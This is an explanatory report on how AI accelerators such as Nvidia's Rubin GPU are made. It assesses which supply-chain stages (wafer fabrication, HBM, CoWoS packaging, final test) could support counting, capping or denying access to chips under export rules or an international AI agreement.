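# Which semiconductor supply-chain stages best support counting and capping AI accelerators

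## How an AI accelerator is made and who makes each part

An AI accelerator is a processor designed mainly for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) from the American company Nvidia and TPUs (tensor processing units) from Google. AI developers install them by the tens of thousands. The number matters because more computing power lets a developer train better models and run them at scale, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

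An international agreement to limit AI computing power could therefore try to limit the supply of accelerators. Chips suit that purpose better than the other ingredients of AI because they are physical goods that must be manufactured and shipped, inspectors can count them, and only a handful of firms can produce the current ones. Datasets, research ideas and trained models are easily copied. Limiting chips is an imperfect control, since better software gets more work out of the same hardware, but governments still use it. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes American restrictions on advanced chips, the machines that make them, the memory used alongside them and packaging equipment. Those rules keep goods from certain buyers. A limit on the world's total would also require a count, and the items available to count differ at each step of manufacture.

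Nvidia's Rubin GPU is a convenient example to follow from order to server. Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that its Vera Rubin NVL72, a refrigerator-sized rack of Rubin GPUs and companion processors, had begun volume shipments in the third quarter. Two weeks later, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* that Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month. At 72 GPUs per rack, that is about 72,000 accelerators a month from one product line.

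### The layout and the order

Nvidia designs its chips and owns no chip factory. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names outside firms for every stage of production and states that Nvidia does not assemble, test or package its products. The first thing a designer like this hands over is a file containing the chip design, although its customers see it as the maker of the accelerator.

The file is the finished layout, a drawing of the shapes on every layer of the chip. It goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The foundry turns the layout into a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for all or part of a layer. Making the masks takes some weeks and happens once for each version of a design. The designer can then order more chips from the same masks for years, so the layout alone is no guide to volume. The foundry files the design under a product code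 and gives each mask an identification number. It also keeps the purchase orders, which are a guide to volume because they state how many wafers the customer wants and when.

Nvidia is by far the largest designer of accelerators, followed by Google, AMD and Amazon. The research group Epoch AI estimates in the *Methodology* for its chip component data that Nvidia's products took about 69% of the world's high-bandwidth memory supply by value in 2025 and 59% of the main type of advanced packaging. Google and Amazon often work through intermediaries. Broadcom is Google's long-standing partner for TPUs, and Marvell and Alchip support Amazon's in-house chip team. These partners hold finished chips until they ship, and the chips do not appear in Google's or Amazon's accounts during that time, so a factory's paperwork may list the partner instead of the designer.

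### Printing the wafers

Foundries make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. According to IAPS, a wafer goes through hundreds of process steps on dozens of kinds of machine. Each machine adds or removes a little material until the transistors and wiring are complete. In lithography, the critical step, a machine projects the pattern of a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and the pattern guides the etching or deposition that follows. The foundry repeats this layer by layer.

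Most layers need only older machines that work with deep ultraviolet light. For the finest patterns the foundry uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, with light of a much shorter wavelength. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, which cost up to nearly $400 million each. A wafer visits them repeatedly. Before TSMC's 3-nanometre process reached volume production, the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis expected it to need 30 to 35 EUV exposures per wafer; TSMC has since simplified the process, so the present figure is probably lower. (Names such as "3-nanometre" label a generation of manufacturing technology and no longer correspond to a particular dimension on the chip.)

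The Taiwanese company TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's leading-edge manufacturing capacity (5 nanometres and below), by Epoch AI's central estimate. Vera Rubin depends on TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre processes. The same production lines also make chips for phones, PCs and networking equipment, and accelerators from the four largest designers used only about a tenth of leading-edge wafers in 2025.

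The foundry closely tracks each wafer in its factory, or fab, although nothing passes between companies at this stage. Wafers travel in lots, usually of up to 25, inside sealed carriers. Each lot has a number, each wafer has a laser-marked identifier, and the factory's control software logs which machine processed which lot and when. Engineers need this log to trace a defect back to a faulty machine. With it, the foundry also knows at any hour how many wafers of each product are in progress.

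This is the longest step. SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC takes about three months to turn a blank wafer into a finished one with its 5-nanometre process, and well over three months with its 3-nanometre process. TSMC publishes no figure for Rubin, but about four months is a fair guess. The trade association ECIA gives a wider range for semiconductors in general, from an average of 12 weeks to more than six months, including assembly, testing and transport. The foundry bills the customer when the wafers are finished, and Epoch AI estimates the price at around $20,000 per 3-nanometre wafer.

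### Wafer test and dicing

A finished wafer carries a grid of identical chips, called dies before they are packaged. A speck of dust or a flaw in a single layer can ruin a die, and larger dies are more likely to have such a defect. Epoch AI puts the share of working dies at 50–85% on leading-edge processes. Accelerator dies are about as large as dies can be. The B200, Nvidia's previous-generation GPU, has two processor dies close to the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, according to a teardown by the analysis firm TechInsights, *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025). Rubin also has two large processor dies, so 1,000 racks a month require some 144,000 working dies.

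To find the good dies, a tester lowers fine probes onto the contacts of each die and runs electrical checks. The results are recorded in a wafer map, a grid that marks each position on the wafer with a grade or a fail. A saw or laser then cuts the wafer apart (dicing), and the machine that picks up the dies uses the map to leave the failed ones behind. Before testing, a foundry can report how many wafers it has made but can only estimate how many good dies they contain. The map provides that number. Foundries and designers keep these maps confidential because they reveal the yield, which both treat as a trade secret.

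Testing and dicing take one to four weeks, according to Epoch AI. The working dies then go to a packaging plant, which may be nearby or overseas. TSMC now also makes wafers for Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell, in Arizona, but these chips still had to travel to Taiwan for completion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S*. A designer can also hold finished dies in a die bank, a stock kept for later packaging, so the date on the wafer record doesn't reliably show when an accelerator will appear.

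### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies data fast enough to keep an accelerator's processor dies from sitting idle much of the time. An HBM unit is a stack of memory dies with vertical connections running through them, and it sits millimetres from the processor. Each Rubin GPU has eight stacks of the newest generation, HBM4. That is 576 stacks per rack and, by 박's calculation, 576,000 a month at the current rate of shipment.

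SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply almost all HBM. SK hynix has led the market, and Samsung has been selling HBM4 for Vera Rubin since early 2026. The three companies run their own fabs, which process memory wafers much as a foundry processes its wafers. They then test, thin and stack the dies, and test the stacks. This takes months and has to start well before work on the package that will hold the memory.

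Nvidia buys the memory itself, so each stack changes owner before it is packaged with a processor. The sale leaves an invoice at the memory maker, an inventory entry at Nvidia and a receipt at the packaging plant. The stacks have lot numbers, and the industry standard for HBM provides for an electronic register, readable by test equipment, with the maker's code, the week of manufacture and a serial number. Some stacks are kept in storage. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. It does not break that figure down, so Epoch AI assumes that about half (range 30–70%) of the part belonging to data-centre GPUs was HBM.

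### Advanced packaging and final test

Ordinary packaging puts one die in a protective case with electrical contacts. Advanced packaging joins several dies and memory stacks into a unit that behaves as one chip. TSMC's version is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), after the order of the steps. The plant first places processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very dense wiring made in wafer form. It then cuts this wafer into separate modules and mounts each on a substrate, a small board that connects it to the rest of the computer. The "CoWoS wafers" in industry statistics are these interposer wafers, so their numbers are not directly comparable with those for the wafers that hold processor dies.

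TSMC also dominates this stage, and I-Connect007, a trade publication, reported in late 2025 that all its CoWoS plants were in Taiwan. But Nvidia is paying two other companies, Amkor and Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL), to expand. They are among the largest outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs), which package and test chips that others have made. The full announcement, reproduced in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout*, describes new SPIL lines in Taiwan that will make interposers and do assembly and testing, with added capacity by mid-2029. Amkor is to build in Arizona and South Korea under agreements worth nearly $3 billion. By the end of the decade, packaging will probably involve more sites and more companies than in 2026.

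The parts of an accelerator first come together at the packaging plant. For products this expensive, the plant normally logs which dies, from which wafer, and which memory stacks went into each package, and puts a machine-readable code on the outside. It keeps these records because, if the joining fails, it has to scrap working processor dies and HBM along with the package, and someone must bear the loss. Epoch AI puts the success rate at 95–99% for the simpler form of CoWoS and somewhat lower for the newer form that Blackwell introduced.

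The packaging company or a specialist such as King Yuan Electronics in Taiwan then does the final test. Testers run each package at working speed and temperature and sort the packages into product grades. If a GPU has a few faulty sections, the manufacturer can permanently switch them off and sell it as a lesser model. By this stage, the package also has an electronic identity that software can read for the rest of the package's life. Packaging, final assembly and final test together take about eight weeks.

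### Boards, racks and delivery

In the last stage, contract manufacturers solder the packages to boards along with power components, fit the boards into servers and the servers into racks, connect the cooling and test the whole system. Nvidia's annual report names Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet as contract manufacturers. Boards, servers and racks each get a serial number, and manufacturers have to know which board went into which rack to honour warranties. The goods ship with an invoice, a packing list and, if they cross a border, a customs declaration. The first Vera Rubin production rack took one month to reach a customer.

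After that, accelerators become harder to trace. The maker knows the first buyer, but that buyer may be a server company or a distributor rather than the data centre's operator.

Together these steps take at least half a year. Epoch AI's step times imply 9 to 12 weeks from finished wafer to finished accelerator, consistent with the 10 weeks it assumes in its methodology and the 12 it gives in its *FAQ*. Fabricating the wafer takes three months or more before that, and rack assembly takes some weeks afterward. Companies report longer times. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in July 2025 that restarting production of the H20, an older GPU for the Chinese market, would take nine months, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Adds 300K H20 Orders on China Demand Surge* (2025). Nvidia has also reported lead times of more than 12 months during shortages. Designers probably spend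 the extra time waiting for a place on the production lines and for memory.

Many accelerators are therefore partly built at any given time. In January 2026, Nvidia had $8.8 billion of unfinished goods on its books, valued at cost and covering all its business lines. Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of the GPUs among them had already entered packaging. If every foundry stopped putting new accelerator wafers into production, customers would still receive new accelerators for months.

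## Counting, capping and denying access as different jobs

Governments that wanted to limit AI computing power could use a stage of chip manufacture in up to three ways. Counting means finding out how many accelerators pass through the stage in a given period. Capping means keeping the number made in that period, or their total performance, below an agreed limit. Denying access means withholding a machine, part or service from a particular buyer, without measuring or limiting what others make. Existing export controls only deny access, so experience with them is poor evidence about whether counting or capping would work.

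*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty with separate rules for counting, capping and denying access. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. An international body would track every new AI chip from fabrication until its installation in a declared data centre. The treaty's executive council could also limit total annual production, so that no member could build up spare capacity and then withdraw. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to non-members. Between members, chip sales would be presumed approved, but machine sales would need the council's consensus, because a chip is useful for only a few years while a factory can keep producing for many.

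Arms control has precedents for counting, capping and denying access, mostly in separate agreements. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors weigh, and sometimes x-ray, large vehicles leaving former missile plants. The START treaty of 1991 capped each side's deployed nuclear warheads at 6,000. CoCom, a Cold War committee of Western states, withheld semiconductors and other technology from the communist bloc but didn't limit what its own members made.

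Counting AI chips has received more attention than capping them or denying access to them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that six included production tracking. Only two included production caps, and those two also included export controls on factory equipment.

### How the jobs come apart

The American restrictions on selling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China deny access without imposing a cap. Chinese companies stocked up before the restrictions took effect in December 2024, and Samsung alone sent them about 7 million stacks that month, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate that Epoch AI cites. Chinese purchases then fell sharply. But the world market for HBM nearly doubled, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, and Nvidia's consumption rose from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion. American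 designers took up much of the memory that China could no longer buy.

Denial can also come too late to affect production. When the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, Nvidia had already built some 600,000 to 700,000 of the chips, which it then could not ship. An inspector at the packaging plant would have counted them all.

Company accounts let analysts count accelerators but do not cap sales. Nvidia and AMD report their revenue every quarter, and analysts divide it by estimated prices to work out how many accelerators they sold.

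Rationing a part would cap output without the need to identify individual chips. A shortage had roughly this effect in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next, so the number of accelerators they could make probably depended on how fast TSMC added packaging lines. But a ration controls the number of accelerators only loosely, because some accelerators use more of a part than others. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM and the older H100 carries 80, so the memory for one B300 could equip three H100s.

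A cap of zero needs much less counting than a higher cap. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technological hurdle to verifiably shutting down a chip factory, since satellite images and electricity use would help to confirm the shutdown. They expect that checking whether a working factory stays within a maximum number of chips or makes only authorised designs would take significant extra effort. However, most leading-edge factories also make other products, so shutting them would stop the supply of phone and PC processors as well. If governments wanted to stop only accelerator production, inspectors would still need a way to distinguish accelerators from other chips.

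### What each job requires

Counting requires a stable link between the thing measured and the finished accelerators. For processor wafers the link is a chain of multiplications:

accelerators = wafers × sets of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield

A set is the number of processor dies that one accelerator needs, and the yields are the shares that survive manufacture and packaging. Suppose an inspector knows the exact number of wafers but knows only that the die yield is between 50% and 85%, the range Epoch AI gives for leading-edge processes. The high end of that range implies 70% more accelerators than the low end. Wafer test results would remove most of this uncertainty, and a count of finished packages needs no conversion. The link to accelerator numbers is even weaker further upstream, because the same EUV machine can print both phone processors and accelerators.

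Chips are still worth counting at the factory, before they are in use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres. The supply chain is narrow, covert data centres may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites.

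Capping production requires authority over volume. TSMC currently decides how to divide its scarce 3-nanometre capacity, which makes it a "kingmaker" among its customers, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). A treaty body would need the legal power to overrule such decisions, or the cooperation of governments that have it. Good records don't supply that power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a plan for a worldwide "pause button" on large training runs, accordingly lists traceability and regulatory authority as separate points of intervention. Governments would also have to negotiate the size and unit of the cap.

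A cap on a part also fails if designers can replace the part. TSMC's CoWoS packaging is easier to replace than its market share suggests. According to Chiam and colleagues, outsourced packaging companies such as Amkor and ASE's subsidiary SPIL can do CoWoS work, and Nvidia turned to Amkor to package H200 accelerators destined for China. Amazon's and Google's accelerator programmes are also adopting Intel's rival packaging technology, EMIB, to different degrees. A cap on TSMC alone would shift some orders to these other suppliers.

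Denying access has the fewest requirements. It needs a supplier that refuses to sell and a buyer with no alternative, and neither has to know how many accelerators exist. This is easiest to arrange when there is only one supplier, as with ASML's EUV machines. For HBM, three companies in two countries would all have to refuse. Even if every supplier refuses, the buyer can use its stockpile for a time, as Chinese companies prepared to do in December 2024, and it has a strong reason to develop its own supply. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list this kind of decoupling among the risks of controlling computing hardware.

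### Five tests for comparing stages

Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing AI through hardware on properties of chips in general, such as being easy to detect and measure. That case doesn't show which stage of manufacture to use, so comparing stages requires narrower tests.

| Test | Question | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-specificity | How much of the stage's output goes into AI accelerators? | Share of wafers, packages or sales value |
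| Number of sites | How many plants would inspectors have to cover? | Plants able to do the work, including those under construction |
| Observability | How well can an outsider establish what the stage produced? | Likely error with public data, and with access to company records |
| Substitutability | Could buyers get the same result from another supplier or method? | Time, cost and lost performance in switching |
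| Function | Does the stage support counting, capping or denial? | Results of the other tests, plus who has authority over the plants |

Published figures on concentration are only a rough guide to the number of sites, because they describe companies. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, measures concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Advanced packaging scores 8,100, HBM 4,174 and chip-design software 2,030. But a company with 90% of a market may have one plant or a dozen. TSMC makes most of its 3-nanometre wafers at a single complex in southern Taiwan, Fab 18, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026). That will change as the company expands. Its chairman, C. C. Wei, said in October 2026 that it had nearly 20 plants under construction around the world. It plans 13 for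 advanced chipmaking and packaging in Taiwan and five or six elsewhere over the next several years, according to 郑's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026). This could double the inspectors' work even if TSMC's market share stayed the same.

Outside analysts have the poorest data on packaging and HBM, the two stages most devoted to AI. TSMC publishes its revenue for each process generation but not its packaging capacity, and the memory makers don't consistently report HBM revenue separately. Inspectors with access to company records would have much better data, since manufacturers already log wafers, memory stacks and packages in detail.

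The tests can conflict. Advanced packaging does well on AI-specificity, but buyers have alternatives to TSMC, and every new packaging company adds sites. EUV machines have a single maker, which needed decades and billions of dollars to develop them, but the machines serve the whole leading edge of the chip industry. Adding up the scores would be a mistake because each job depends on different tests. A stage can be useful for counting even if buyers have several suppliers, as long as inspectors cover all of them. For denial, AI-specificity matters mainly because it determines how much unrelated business refusing supply would harm.

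Substitutability also depends on the policy itself. A strict cap on a part makes it scarce, so designers will pay more for a way around it. Nvidia's payments to expand packaging at Amkor and SPIL suggest that a designer with money will readily finance new capacity, even without a cap.

### How much of each stage goes into AI accelerators

AI-specificity is the easiest test to quantify. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of the 3- to 5-nanometre logic wafers it produced (which hold processors). A limit on all such wafers would therefore have mainly affected other products.

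No company publishes these shares, so Epoch AI infers them from revenue and chip specifications. It first estimates how many accelerators of each type the designers sold, using the revenue of the relevant business, an average price and an assumed mix of products. It adds chips that the designers had built but not sold, including the H20s blocked by export controls. It then shifts the total back by some weeks, because the factories used the wafers and memory before the sale. Finally, it uses each chip's die size, memory capacity and package area, along with assumed yields, to convert the number of accelerators into quantities of wafers, packaging and HBM.

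The last step is to divide these quantities by world supply. For logic wafers, Epoch AI starts from TSMC's published revenue. TSMC earned about $8 billion from 3-nanometre wafers in the fourth quarter of 2025, which is 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. Epoch AI assumes TSMC has 90% of world capacity, so the world total is about 445,000. For CoWoS, it draws a straight line between analysts' year-end figures, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. For HBM, it uses public estimates of market size, such as Micron's, and measures supply in dollars to match them. The largest designers' share is probably higher by value than by number of stacks, since they buy the newest and most expensive memory.

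Almost every input is uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each a range and repeats the calculation with random draws from those ranges, 10,000 times in its quarterly dataset, to obtain a median and a 90% interval. That dataset puts the 2025 shares at about 90% for HBM, 87% for CoWoS and 10% for logic, slightly below the headline figures. Part of the difference probably arises because the headline estimate counts logic dies 16 weeks before the accelerator ships, while the dataset counts them 10 weeks before, when world supply was larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives 11% for logic and 80–85% for CoWoS after the packaging shortage eased. These revisions are far smaller than the gap between logic and the other two components.

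Comparing Epoch AI's estimates with those of other analysts gives some idea of their likely error. Its estimate of Nvidia's CoWoS use in 2024, 187,000 wafers, is within 3% of JP Morgan's. For Google's TPUs in 2025, Epoch AI estimates 81,000 wafers and JP Morgan 96,000, perhaps because JP Morgan included other chips that Google's partner Broadcom works on. Nvidia's write-down of its H20s allowed a more direct check. Dividing the $1.9 billion written off by Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of one H20 gives 600,000 to 700,000 units, which agrees with independent reports.

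Errors of this size are tolerable when comparing stages but not when enforcing a cap. Nvidia was shipping about 72,000 Rubin GPUs a month in late 2026, and at that rate a 10% error on this product line alone would exceed 86,000 accelerators a year. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, would require monitoring any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s.

The estimate also covers only four American designers. Epoch AI groups chips from Huawei, Meta, Microsoft and others under "Other", together with idle capacity, components in storage and error, so the true share for AI is probably somewhat higher than the four designers' share. Sharp changes in "Other" are informative. For HBM, it rose to more than a third of supply in late 2024, when Chinese companies were stockpiling, and fell to 15% in the next quarter.

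The figure for logic is the most out of date. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* still covered only 2024 and 2025. Since those years, Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3 have moved to 3-nanometre processes, and Google has greatly increased its output of 3-nanometre TPUs. In March, Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Their figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because they include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers and leave out the 5-nanometre family. TSMC's own results use a still broader category, high-performance computing, which includes much besides accelerators. It brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones brought in 21%, according to 郑.

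Accelerators almost certainly account for more than a tenth of leading-edge wafers by now, though none of these figures covers accelerators alone. The share also depends on which processes count as leading-edge. Phone makers are moving to TSMC's 2-nanometre process, which brought in 8% of the company's wafer revenue in the third quarter and is outside the range that Epoch AI measures.

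## Defining an AI accelerator and recognising one during manufacture

An agreement to count or cap accelerators first has to define them. A list of product names would go out of date with every new generation and would miss a chip sold under an unlisted name. The alternative is to count any chip that exceeds a threshold on a chosen measure of performance. This works for finished chips because their makers publish specifications and laboratories can test their speed. Inspectors in a factory see only wafers, files and parts, so they also need signs that a chip will exceed the threshold once complete. US officials have tried all of these approaches for export controls since 2022, and chip designers have repeatedly found ways to stay just inside the rules.

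### Measuring performance

The American measure is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, currently defines it in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and these operations make up most of a neural network's computation. The formula includes a factor of 2 because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. A chip can often do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length makes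 the two speeds comparable. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result is used, and if it has several processing units, their results are added.

Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists a speed of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. BIS excludes sparsity, and without it the speed is 1,979 trillion. This speed already includes the factor of 2 in the TPP formula, so the TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The 16-bit speed is half as high, so multiplying it by 16 gives the same TPP.

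A second measure relates performance to the amount of silicon:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area is the total area of all logic dies with non-planar transistors, the raised kind that replaced flat transistors in advanced processes. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4.

BIS's strictest category, called 3A090.a, takes in chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. A second category, 3A090.b, starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt from both if their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's published specifications give these results:

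| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H20, for the Chinese market | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Neither |
| V100, from 2017 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | Neither |
| RTX 4090, for gaming | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4090 D, for gaming in China | 4,700 | 609 | 7.7 | Exempt |

Without the density test, a buyer could replace one powerful chip with several weaker ones. The test makes this expensive because a data-centre chip with a TPP just under 4,800 needs more than 810 square millimetres of silicon to stay out of 3A090.a, and a lithography machine can expose only about 858 square millimetres in a single exposure.

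TPP can also be used to measure whole data centres, because the values of individual chips can be added up. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that they will go to a data centre supplying significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP, counted across linked sites so that an operator can't avoid it by spreading the chips out. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or about 330 B200s at roughly 36,000 TPP each. Nvidia's figures for a Vera Rubin rack imply 10 to 14 million TPP, depending on whether training or inference speed is used, so one or two racks would reach the threshold. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a far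 lower limit of 16 H100s, or about 253,000 TPP.

### Choosing the threshold

In 2022, BIS combined a limit on a chip's processing speed with a limit on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but kept their processing speed. According to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, BIS found that such chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test and added one for performance density.

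Nvidia then designed the H20 around the new limits. It uses the same die as the H100 with much of the arithmetic hardware switched off, and its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. But its memory is faster than the H100's. TPP doesn't measure memory speed, which often determines how fast a chip can run a trained model. The April 2025 restriction on the H20 therefore referred to memory and interconnect bandwidth.

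Newer rules use both TPP and memory bandwidth. In January 2026, BIS (2026) began case-by-case review of sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. AMD's specifications imply a TPP of about 20,900 for the MI325X and list a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, so officials seem to have set the limits just above an existing product.

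A production cap would give designers the same incentive to keep chips just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes each uncounted chip less useful, but it also covers more gaming GPUs and other products that the agreement isn't meant to limit. The exemption for chips not marketed for data centres excludes gaming products, but it depends partly on how the seller describes them. Someone could still install thousands of RTX 4090 Ds in a data centre.

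### Signs visible before the chip is finished

When a foundry accepts an order, it knows the process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, that the chip will use. The BIS threshold covers nodes of 16/14 nanometres and below, plus any process with non-planar transistors. This includes many chips besides the most powerful accelerators. The V100 had one of the largest dies of its day and used a 12-nanometre process that TSMC had developed from its 16-nanometre one, yet its TPP was only 2,000. The same range of processes also produces chips for phones, televisions and cars (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). A designer can avoid the threshold by using an older process, but the chip will perform much worse. Google's first TPU, from 2015, was a 28-nanometre chip with a TPP of about 730. It would take more than 20 of them to match the TPP of one H100,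 and they could run models but not train them.

Die area is in the layout file, and anyone with a finished chip can measure it. It distinguishes the H100 from phone processors, which are often around 100 square millimetres, but not from large gaming GPUs or the biggest network switch chips. Designers can also easily reduce it by splitting a processor into several small dies and joining them in the package, as AMD already does for engineering reasons. AMD's MI300X has a TPP of about 20,900, more than the H100's, but its eight compute dies measure only about 115 square millimetres each, so an inspector could mistake a wafer of them for phone chips.

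BIS lets a foundry estimate a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the number of transistors that the process node can fit into a square millimetre. Outside analysts put that density at about 138 million for TSMC's 5-nanometre family, which gives 112 billion transistors for the H100, compared with a true count of 80 billion. BIS accepts the overestimate because a die with an estimated count below the limit certainly has a true count below it too. In close cases, the foundry can get a better estimate by running standard verification software on the layout file.

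Other products also exceed the 30 billion transistors that BIS now uses as its main limit, including the RTX 4090 (76 billion), Apple's M3 Ultra desktop processor (184 billion) and large server processors. A designer can again stay below the limit by splitting the chip. BIS describes a customer ordering dies just under the limit and hiring a separate company to package them into something more powerful. The relevant number is therefore the total for the package, which a foundry may not know when it makes the wafers.

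The layout also shows the arithmetic hardware as blocks of multipliers repeated many times across the die, which is the most direct evidence of performance before the chip is made. Google's first TPU had 65,536 multiply-accumulate units running at 700 megahertz. Counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations, that gives its published speed of 92 trillion operations per second. Gaming GPUs have similar blocks, while phone and server processors usually devote much less of their area to them. A designer could disguise the blocks by breaking up the regular pattern or describing it as graphics hardware, but the multipliers would still take up space.

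The foundry holds the layout file, but BIS notes that contracts can prohibit foundries from analysing a customer's design, and that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. One reason is that the layout doesn't fix the clock speed or show which blocks the manufacturer will later switch off. The H100 and the H20 share a layout, but the H100 has more than six times the TPP of the H20. An examiner could establish the highest performance that a design allows, and a cautious agreement would count every die at that value.

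HBM connections are easier to recognise. Each stack up to the HBM3E generation needs 1,024 data lines, and each HBM4 stack needs 2,048. These lines require a dense interface at the edge of the die and a matching pattern of tiny solder bumps, so both the foundry and the packaging plant can see them. Current gaming GPUs use cheaper memory and don't have these connections, but some server processors, such as Intel's Xeon Max, do, and so do Broadcom's Jericho network chips and some reprogrammable chips. A designer could also move the interface to a separate die, or build an accelerator that uses no HBM.

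A packaging plant's operator knows how many processor dies and memory stacks go into each unit, so it can add up the transistors and silicon area without guessing what the dies will become, as earlier stages must. Advanced packaging is itself a fairly good sign of an accelerator, because accelerators use most of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but Apple's largest desktop processors and some server processors also use forms of it. The obvious way to evade inspection at this stage is to ship the dies to an uninspected plant.

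The test program is the last sign before sale that a chip is an accelerator. It specifies which blocks to test, which faulty or unwanted ones to disable, and what clock speed to run at, which the layout does not show. The designer and the test company both have it. Every chip has a test program, so only its contents distinguish an accelerator, and a gaming GPU's program would look much like an accelerator's. A dishonest designer could also write a program that runs the chip slowly or leaves some blocks untested, then unlock the full performance with software after delivery.

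Independent tests of finished chips would expose some of this. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the January 2026 rule on sales to China requires tests at a laboratory in the United States, which can choose a representative sample from each batch. The rule also caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped for use in the United States, so enforcing the cap requires counting shipments.

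### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

Before 2025, BIS mainly expected foundries to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. It then concluded that smaller chips could also exceed the performance threshold and that customers might misstate what they were ordering. In the best-known case, chips ordered from TSMC ended up in Huawei accelerators. In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. When a foundry or an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) wants to export a logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below, BIS presumes that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. The presumption of data-centre use removes the exemption for consumer products.

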